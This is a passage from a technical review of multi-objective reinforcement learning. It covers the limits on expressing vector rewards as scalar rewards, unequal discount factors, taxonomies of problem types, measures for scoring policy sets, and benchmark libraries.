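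In the one-state example, ranking by the smaller component puts the repeated coin toss, worth $(15,15)$, above both always taking $a_1$ and always taking $a_2$. No scalar reward gives this ranking, because under any scalar reward the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the two constant policies, so it can't be higher than both.

Skalse and Abate obtain the same negative result for lexicographic order, for counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and for maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. The exceptions are trivial, such as a constraint that every policy satisfies. Skalse and Abate explain the maximin case by saying that the best choice may depend on past rewards. That explanation fits ESR better than their own definition of maximin, which uses average returns, because the coin toss is optimal for average returns without memory.

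Skalse and Abate's test requires a scalar reward to rank every policy correctly. If the reward only has to make the desired policy optimal, one exists for any deterministic stationary policy. It gives 1 for the action that the policy takes in each state and 0 for the others. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter test because training rarely finds an optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank suboptimal policies correctly.

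### Sets of acceptable policies

A user may only divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks defined this way cannot be expressed by any single Markov reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks whether several rewards can express more of these tasks, counting a policy as acceptable if its value on each reward reaches a lower bound.

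Suppose a process alternates between two states whatever the agent does, and the same two actions are available in each. The user accepts the two deterministic policies that take different actions in the two states and rejects the two that take the same action in both. The accepted pair's occupancy measures have the same sum as the rejected pair's, so under any scalar reward the two pairs' values also have the same sum. No scalar reward can therefore rank both accepted policies above both rejected ones.

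Miura solves the problem with a two-component reward. Action $a_1$ gives a reward of $(0,0)$, $a_2$ gives $(1,-1)$, and the value vector must be at least $(2,-8)$ in each component. With $\gamma=0.9$, the accepted policies have values of about $(5.3,-5.3)$ and about $(4.7,-4.7)$. Always taking $a_1$ has value $(0,0)$, which violates the first bound, and always taking $a_2$ has value $(10,-10)$, which violates the second.

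Miura proves that vector rewards with lower bounds can separate any accepted deterministic policies from any rejected ones, as long as no accepted policy has the same occupancy measure as a rejected one. The proof may use a separate reward for each rejected policy, which could mean billions of rewards in a process with 20 states and three actions.

Lower bounds on value vectors also cannot express every preference over randomised policies. Someone might accept always taking $a_1$ and always taking $a_2$ but reject tossing a coin between them at every step. The coin toss meets any lower bounds that both constant policies meet, however many rewards there are.

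### SER compared with ESR

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives by the rankings of stationary policies that each can express. It proves that SER can express every ranking that ESR can.

The proof gives SER a separate reward for each possible transition, so the value vector lists how often each transition occurs. For stationary policies, these frequencies determine the probability of every trajectory, so some function of the value vector equals the ESR score.

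The converse is false. Suppose someone wants an outcome to occur with probability at least one half but does not care how far above one half it is. SER can express this preference with a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. An ESR score is an average over runs, so if it rewards the outcome at all, it keeps rising as the outcome becomes more likely.

The inclusion is of little practical use, because a process with 20 states and three actions would need 1,200 rewards, one for each transition, and an arbitrary function of all of them. It also fails for policies with memory. In the one-state example, tossing a coin once and tossing it at every step have the same occupancy measure, so they have equal value under SER even with an extra reward for each transition. Their values can differ under ESR, for example when utility is the smaller component.

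### Unequal discount factors

Even a weighted sum can lack an equivalent Markov reward if the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Work pays 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play pays 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. The agent adds the two discounted values:

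| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Playing today is worth 0.50 and working today 0.30, but discounted to today, playing tomorrow is worth only $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and working tomorrow $0.9\times0.3=0.27$. The next day, the agent again compares 0.50 with 0.30 and plays. It postpones work forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

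The Bellman equation shows what goes wrong. For weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the combined value splits into

$$w_1r_1+w_2r_2+w_1\gamma_1V_1'+w_2\gamma_2V_2',$$

where $V_1'$ and $V_2'$ are the values from the next step on. To use the same weights at the next step, the agent needs a single $\gamma$ for which the last two terms always equal $\gamma(w_1V_1'+w_2V_2')$. That requires $\gamma_1=\gamma_2$.

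Pitis derives a general impossibility theorem from this conflict. The theorem assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that tomorrow's plans are ranked the same way today as they will be tomorrow. It also assumes that plans that are equally good on every objective are equally good overall. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values. No Markov rule for combining the objectives can meet these conditions for arbitrary discount factors.

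The solution is to multiply the weight of objective $i$ by $\gamma_i/\gamma$ after each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for the combined reward. If $\gamma=1$, the weights after one step are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Work then scores 0.27 and play 0.25, so the agent keeps to its plan. The combined reward is Markov again if the state includes one extra number per objective. When the discount factors are constant, the state only needs to include the time step instead.

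Storing a vector doesn't solve the problem by itself, because an agent that learns the two values separately but adds them with fixed weights at every step also plays forever.

Changing the weights has its own drawback, because the agent's initial preferences govern all its later choices. After ten steps, the weight on play has fallen to about 0.3% of the weight on work. Pitis suggests gradually discounting past preferences so that current ones regain influence. In one test, the agent's preferences shifted over ten steps towards occasional play. With the right setting, the agent played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every tenth step. Judged by its initial preferences, this was worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for playing once and then always working.

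### Imitating strict priority with large weights

The best reply for scalar rewards is that practical problems do not require an exact copy of the user's ranking. Consider a choice between $(1.00,0)$ and $(0.99,100)$ when the first objective has strict priority. A weighted sum picks the first option if

$$1.00\,w_1>0.99\,w_1+100\,w_2,$$

which means that $w_1/w_2$ must exceed 10,000.

The same approach works in any known finite environment with a common discount factor. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a smallest non-zero gap $\delta$ between their values on the first objective and a largest difference $D$ on the second. Any ratio of the first objective's weight to the second's above $D/\delta$ gives a lexicographically optimal policy, with ties on the first objective broken by the second.

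This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the weights reproduce only the optimum. Suppose the agent can also choose $(0,0)$, and the ratio is 20,000. Mixing $(0,0)$ with the first option can give $(0.496,0)$, and mixing it with the second can give $(0.495,50)$. The first mixture is better under strict priority, but the second has the larger weighted sum, 9,950 compared with 9,920. A learner that has not yet found the optimum could therefore move in the wrong direction.

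No single weight ratio works in every environment. For any ratio $M$, there is an environment where the agent must choose between $(1,0)$ and $(1-\delta,100)$ with $\delta$ below $100/M$. The second option then has the higher weighted sum, even though it is worse on the first objective. Very small gaps arise when an action slightly changes the probability of an accident. Delay also shrinks the gap. With $\gamma=0.9$, one unit of the first objective 100 steps from now is worth about 0.000027 today, so the ratio must exceed about 37,600 for that unit to outweigh one unit of the second objective now.

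The lexicographic rewards that Shakerinava and colleagues derive from preferences do not depend on the environment, whereas a designer has to choose a large weight to suit the gaps in a particular environment.

### Specifying the reward

Even if a suitable scalar reward exists, someone has to specify it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that calling a squirrel's reward "survival" doesn't help an engineer build a signal that produces squirrel-like behaviour. They expect separate rewards for safety, travel time and energy use to be easier to specify and to make bad decisions easier to diagnose. They propose that an agent prepare policies for many possible trade-offs so that people can choose one, review its results and revise the choice. They acknowledge that this may not keep a superhuman agent under control.

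With a vector reward, people still have to choose a trade-off, but they can postpone the choice and revisit it. A computer can help design a scalar reward when the environment is known and the user can list acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

Writing a scalar reward that expresses a task can require knowledge of the environment that the designer lacks. Skalse and Abate give the example of telling an agent always to remain able to return to its starting point. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this instruction, but the designer has to work out which states the agent can return from. The resulting reward may be wrong in other environments, and reinforcement learning is meant for environments that the designer does not fully understand.

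### Learning from the reward

A reward can express a goal exactly and still be almost useless for learning. Subramani and colleagues prove that one scalar reward, followed by an arbitrary function of the return, can express every ranking that ESR can express with a vector. Their method encodes the whole run in the return. In the one-state example, let the three actions give rewards of 1, 2 and 3, with a discount factor of 0.1. If a run begins $a_1,a_3,a_2$, its return begins 1.32, and the later digits record the later actions. A function can decode these digits and calculate any utility, but the tenth action changes the return by at most two billionths.

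When the first objective has a large weight, noise in it can hide differences in the second. Suppose two options each earn 1 on the first objective with 99% probability and 0 otherwise, while on the second objective one always earns 100 and the other always earns 101. With weights of 20,000 and 1, each option's scalar return has a standard deviation of about 1,990, but the expected returns differ by only 1. A learner would need about 16 million trials of each option to reduce the standard error of each average to 0.5.

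A learner that stores the two objectives separately can detect the difference between 100 and 101 after one trial of each option, but it still has to recognise the tie on the first objective. After 5,000 trials of each option, the two estimated success rates differ by less than 0.005 about 99% of the time, so treating differences below 0.005 as ties usually gives the right result here. That tolerance also depends on the problem, since it would hide any real difference in success rates smaller than 0.005.

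## How the surveys classify problems and score solutions

Replacing a reward vector with a scalar requires choosing a utility function, including any weights, and then constructing an equivalent ordinary MDP. Roijers and colleagues organise their survey around situations where one of these steps is impossible, impractical or unwise.

### When to keep the objectives separate

They describe three scenarios. In the first, called unknown weights, the form of the utility function is known during planning, but the weights become known only afterward. The fluctuating price of pollution credits in the transport example is one such weight.

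In the second, decision support, nobody can write down the weights at any stage. A new train line might shorten journeys but spoil a beautiful view, and committee members may disagree about how much the view matters. Although an economist could estimate the loss from the fall in nearby house prices, Roijers and colleagues argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, so the agent should offer a set of policies and let people pick. The algorithm's task is the same as in planning with unknown weights.

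In the third scenario, known weights, the user can state the utility function in advance, but it is non-linear. The agent needs only one policy, but converting the problem to a scalar one may still be a bad idea because the utility is no longer additive over time, and restoring additivity can require far too many states.

Hayes and colleagues add three scenarios. In the first, the agent learns the user's preferences while it learns about the environment, by asking the user to rank possible solutions. In the second, the preferences change over time, as when a new government inherits a programme of military purchases. In the third, the user reviews the chosen policy before using it and can revise the problem itself. For example, a city may find that its traffic controller, which treats pollution as one objective, concentrates pollution around a school. The city can then make pollution near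 schools a separate objective.

They also argue that separate objectives make decisions easier to explain. Suppose a robot breaks a vase. With a single reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then check whether the robot misjudged the risk or gave it too much weight.

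### The table of problem types

Roijers and colleagues classify problems by whether the utility function is a weighted sum or merely increasing, whether the agent must supply one policy or several, and whether policies may randomise. The last column of the table below applies their classification to the one-state example, using the smaller component of the value vector as the known non-linear utility function.

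| Utility function | Policies needed | Randomisation | Solution | One-state example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One | Makes no difference | One deterministic stationary policy | Always $a_1$, if the first objective has more weight |
| Weighted sum | Several | Makes no difference | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies | Always $a_1$ and always $a_2$ |
| Increasing | One | Not allowed | One deterministic policy, which may change over time | The balanced sequence, worth (15, 15) |
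| Increasing | One | Allowed | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | One coin toss between always $a_1$ and always $a_2$ |
| Increasing | Several | Not allowed | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, which may change over time | A different sequence for every point from (30, 0) to (0, 30) |
| Increasing | Several | Allowed | Convex coverage set, whose policies the user can mix | Always $a_1$ and always $a_2$, in any proportion |

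The policy that always takes $a_3$ does not appear in the last column. It would appear if policies had to be both deterministic and stationary, for instance because a simple controller cannot keep track of time, since all three constant policies would then be undominated. The table has no row for this case.

It also has no row for lexicographic order, which no utility function represents. Someone who filed this order under non-linear functions would search for mixtures or for policies that change over time, although one deterministic stationary policy is enough in a discounted problem. Roijers and colleagues exclude constraints because any policy that satisfies them ranks above any policy that doesn't. Even so, the fourth row gives the right kind of solution for constraints on average returns. For example, the earlier solution worth $(18,12)$ is a mixture of two constant policies.

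The table assumes SER, and its most consequential omission is ESR. The coin toss in the fourth row is optimal under SER but has zero utility under ESR. Hayes and colleagues discuss ESR at length but leave the table's solutions unchanged. They noted that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for ESR. Later work on return distributions began to define one. If the user can list some candidate utility functions, an alternative is the algorithm in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026), which learns an ESR policy for each function at the same time.

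### Starting from the user or from the Pareto front

Roijers and colleagues call their method utility-based. It assumes that someone eventually chooses one policy by applying a utility function, even if only in their head. The designer therefore derives the set of solutions from what is known about that function and the permitted policies. An axiomatic approach instead assumes from the start that the Pareto front is the solution. Roijers and colleagues cite a 2013 survey by Liu, Xu and Hu as an example.

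The main reason to start from the user is that it can save a lot of work. In the one-state example, two policies are enough if the user will apply a weighted sum, whereas the Pareto front has infinitely many points. Hayes and colleagues turn this approach into a workflow in which the designer collects what is known about the user's utility, decides which policies to permit, derives the type of solution, chooses an algorithm to find it, and plans how the user will select a policy.

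For the same reason, the surveys reject methods that treat objectives as players in a game and accept a Nash equilibrium as the compromise. Another policy may be better than the equilibrium on every objective, and the equilibrium need not reflect what the user wants.

The argument for starting from the Pareto front is that assumptions about users can be wrong. A designer who assumes a weighted sum will leave out the submarine policy that collects a treasure of 50 in 14 moves, even if the user needs it. The front contains the best deterministic policy for every increasing utility function, provided the user cares about average returns.

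When the designer knows only that more of each objective is better, the two approaches look for the same set of solutions. Hayes and colleagues give such a case in a two-objective version of their dam example, where the objectives are water supply and flood risk. They permit only deterministic policies, so under their method the set to look for is the Pareto front. They trained an evolutionary algorithm that rewards undominated and widely spaced results, and compared it with 30 runs of a similar single-objective algorithm, each using random weights. Most of the single-objective runs ended with nearly the same trade-off, while the evolutionary algorithm found a wide range of trade-offs in one training run.

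### Other ways to sort the field

Drugan (2015), in *Multi-objective optimization perspectives on reinforcement learning algorithms using reward vectors*, sorts methods by how they order solutions. One group uses Pareto dominance, another turns the vector into a scalar, a third relies on preferences stated in advance, and a fourth keeps consulting the user. Lexicographic order belongs to the third group. The second and third groups overlap, because a user can state preferences in advance by supplying a utility function, which also turns the vector into a scalar.

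*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) classifies algorithms rather than problems. Pareto-based algorithms, such as Pareto Q-learning, store sets of value vectors in tables, but training a neural network to output sets of varying size remains difficult. Decomposition avoids this difficulty by splitting the problem into single-objective problems, each with its own weights.

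Felten and colleagues describe a decomposition algorithm by separate design choices, including how it combines the objectives, how it picks and adjusts weights, which policies it keeps in an archive of the best found so far, and how much the policies share. Sharing ranges from none, where each policy has its own network, to a single network that takes the weights as input. In between, policies can share some layers, start from a neighbour's parameters, or learn from each other's experience. Most existing algorithms combine the objectives with a weighted sum, so the lower four rows of the earlier table have received much less attention than the upper two.

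Weng shows that vectors can also arise when there is only one objective but nobody knows the size of its rewards. Suppose each step has a bad, fair or good result, with unknown rewards $x_1<x_2<x_3$. For each policy, let $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ be the expected discounted numbers of bad, fair and good results. Its value is

$$x_1(n_1+n_2+n_3)+(x_2-x_1)(n_2+n_3)+(x_3-x_2)\,n_3 .$$

The gaps $x_2-x_1$ and $x_3-x_2$ are positive, and with a fixed discount factor and an infinite horizon the first sum is the same for all policies. A policy is therefore better for all possible rewards if it has more results that are at least fair and more that are good. With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy with counts $(2,3,5)$ has 8 results that are at least fair and 5 that are good, so it dominates a policy with counts $(3,3,4)$, which has 7 and 4. A policy with counts $(1,5,4)$ has 9 and 4, so neither it nor the first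 policy dominates the other.

Algorithms for the Pareto front thus apply to problems in which people can rank results but not score them. Weng also justifies the Chebyshev function in this setting by showing that, with equal weights, it selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most the user could lose by not knowing the rewards. This holds when the possible gaps are non-negative and add up to 1, because in the worst case one gap is then 1 and the others are 0.

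Recent surveys have widened the field's scope but largely kept its basic categories. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) treats multi-objective reinforcement learning as one application of a wider set of methods, and separates algorithms that use chosen weight vectors from those that learn the whole Pareto set. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents' behaviour, still divides the field into single-policy and multi-policy methods. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) review the field from an ethical perspective, which they found no earlier survey had done.

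Two surveys cover language models, whose developers want answers that are helpful, harmless and honest at once. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, sorts the methods into four categories, including splitting one reward into interpretable parts, searching for Pareto-optimal trade-offs, and imposing constraints. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, also propose a taxonomy and call for efficient, flexible methods that can adapt a model to individual users.

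### Measures of a solution set

An algorithm that returns several policies needs a score for the whole set. Let $S$ be a set of $n$ value vectors. The common measures are:

- Hypervolume is the volume of the region that lies below at least one vector in $S$ and above a chosen reference point.
- Expected utility is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\bigl[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in S}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\bigr]$, the average utility of users who each pick the best vector for their own weights. The formula also works with non-linear functions.
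- Maximum utility loss is the most that any user loses by choosing from $S$ instead of from all attainable vectors.
- The additive $\varepsilon$ measure is the smallest number that, added to every component of the vectors in $S$, lets them match or exceed every vector on the Pareto front.
- Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions. If $\tilde v_j(i)$ is the $i$th value on objective $j$ after sorting, it equals

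$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(\tilde v_j(i)-\tilde v_j(i+1)\bigr)^2 .$$

The table applies them to three sets from the one-state example. Set A is $\{(30,0),(0,30)\}$, set B is $\{(20,10),(10,20)\}$ and set C is $\{(12,10),(10,12)\}$. The two utility measures assume that utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, and expected utility also assumes that all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

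| Measure | Better if | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Higher | 0 | 300 | 140 |
| Hypervolume from (−20, −20) | Higher | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,020 |
| Expected utility | Higher | 22.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| Maximum utility loss | Lower | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Additive $\varepsilon$ | Lower | 15 | 10 | 18 |
| Sparsity | Lower | 1,800 | 200 | 8 |

Each set ranks first on at least one measure. A is a convex coverage set, so no set can have a higher expected utility when users apply weighted sums. If users instead judged a value vector by its smaller component and couldn't mix policies, B would give them a utility of 10 and A a utility of 0.

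If one set Pareto-dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and which has the larger hypervolume depends on the reference point. B has the larger hypervolume from $(0,0)$, the two are equal from $(-15,-15)$, and A has the larger hypervolume from any lower point on the same diagonal. The hypervolume of a set also doesn't count the value vectors a user can reach by mixing its policies. Mixing the policies in A reaches the whole edge of the triangle, which has a hypervolume of 450 from $(0,0)$, while mixing those in B gives only 350.

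Sparsity is not consistent even with the Pareto order. C has by far the best sparsity score, although a vector in B dominates each vector in C. Sparsity is therefore useful only alongside a measure of quality.

Hayes and colleagues prefer measures based on utility, because a given increase in hypervolume has no clear meaning for a user. In their dam example, one training step almost doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%. This shows that the two measures can differ, but not which one suits the dam's users. They calculated expected utility for weighted sums, although they had allowed for non-linear preferences. The percentages also depend on where the utility scale has its zero.

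Expected utility has a further weakness when one network serves all users. It assumes that each user receives the best policy for their weights, but de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed. Suppose an agent in the one-state example has learned both policies in A but swaps them, so that users who mainly want the first objective get $(0,30)$ and the others get $(30,0)$. The set still scores 22.5, but users receive 7.5 on average.

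### Shared software and what comparisons found

Small differences in experimental setup can change results, so the field has moved towards shared software. In *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Felten, Alegre and colleagues provide two libraries. MO-Gymnasium contains more than 20 environments with a common interface, and MORL-Baselines contains more than ten algorithms. The team trained the algorithms on the environments and published the results with the settings and code versions.

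In their study of decomposition, Felten and colleagues used these libraries to compare algorithms built from their framework with established ones on two tasks, and the measures gave conflicting results on both. In the first task, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah must trade speed against energy use. They trained six policies with separate networks, shared experience and adjustable weights, and repeated the experiment ten times. On hypervolume and expected utility, their algorithm matched or beat two established methods, one of them CAPQL. This counts against the common belief that a single network conditioned on the weights is more efficient than several networks. CAPQL, which uses a single network, sometimes got worse during training, perhaps because it forgot policies it had already learned.

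The established methods had better sparsity scores, however, because they found closely spaced policies at one end of the front. The new method found policies at both ends, and the larger gap between them worsened its score.

In the second task, Deep Sea Treasure, one algorithm used weighted sums and found only the two extreme policies. The other used Chebyshev functions with expected utility policy gradient, and found some of the intermediate treasures but sometimes missed the farthest. The weighted-sum algorithm had the larger hypervolume, but the Chebyshev algorithm did better on sparsity and on inverted generational distance, which measures how far the points on the true front are from the nearest points found.

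The choice of reference point helps to explain this. Felten and colleagues used 50 moves and no treasure. Without discounting, the two extreme policies then cover 3,862 of a possible 4,255 units of hypervolume, or 91%. Van Moffaert and colleagues had earlier used a reference point of 25 moves, with which the same two policies covered 66%. With the 50-move reference point, a learner that found nine of the ten correct policies, missing only the farthest treasure, would score 2,705, less than a learner that found only the two extremes. Felten and colleagues recommend reporting several measures and plotting the fronts whenever possible.

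The benchmarks limit what such comparisons can establish. Most of the benchmarks Hayes and colleagues list have two or three objectives. Researchers know the true front for the small grid problems but not for the simulated robots, where they often have to measure distance from the pooled results of the competing algorithms. De las Heras Molins and colleagues add that slow software has kept experiments short and simple, and have released a faster library called PufferMO. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) provides environments with adjustable settings for testing whether a set of policies still offers good trade-offs when conditions change.

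Hayes and colleagues also warn against scoring a set by the algorithm's own value estimates, which may be noisy or biased. A user could then reject the best policy because its estimate is too low, and choose another whose estimate is too high. They advise running each policy separately to measure its returns before anyone chooses between them.
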